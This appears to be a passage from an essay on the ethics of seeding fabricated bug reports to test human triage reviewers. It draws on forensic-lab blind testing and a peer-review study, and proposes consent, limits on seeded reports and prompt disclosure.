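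Consent is harder with volunteers than with employees. An invented report sent without permission takes as many unpaid hours from a maintainer as the ones that drove curl to end its bounty. But reviewers can agree to a programme without knowing which reports belong to it. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced its blind tests publicly when they began. An orthopaedic journal also let reviewers opt out. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) describes how the journal told potential reviewers that a study would take place within the next year, then sent those who stayed in a fabricated paper with five subtle errors. Reviewers who saw the names of two prestigious authors were more likely to recommend it. The people who stay in such a study may be more confident than those who leave, so their results may overstate how well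 the whole group would do.

A triage team could ask for the same kind of consent, limit the number of seeded reports, and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer records a verdict. If a reviewer confirms a false report, the organiser also has to withdraw it before it reaches a maintainer or receives a CVE number.
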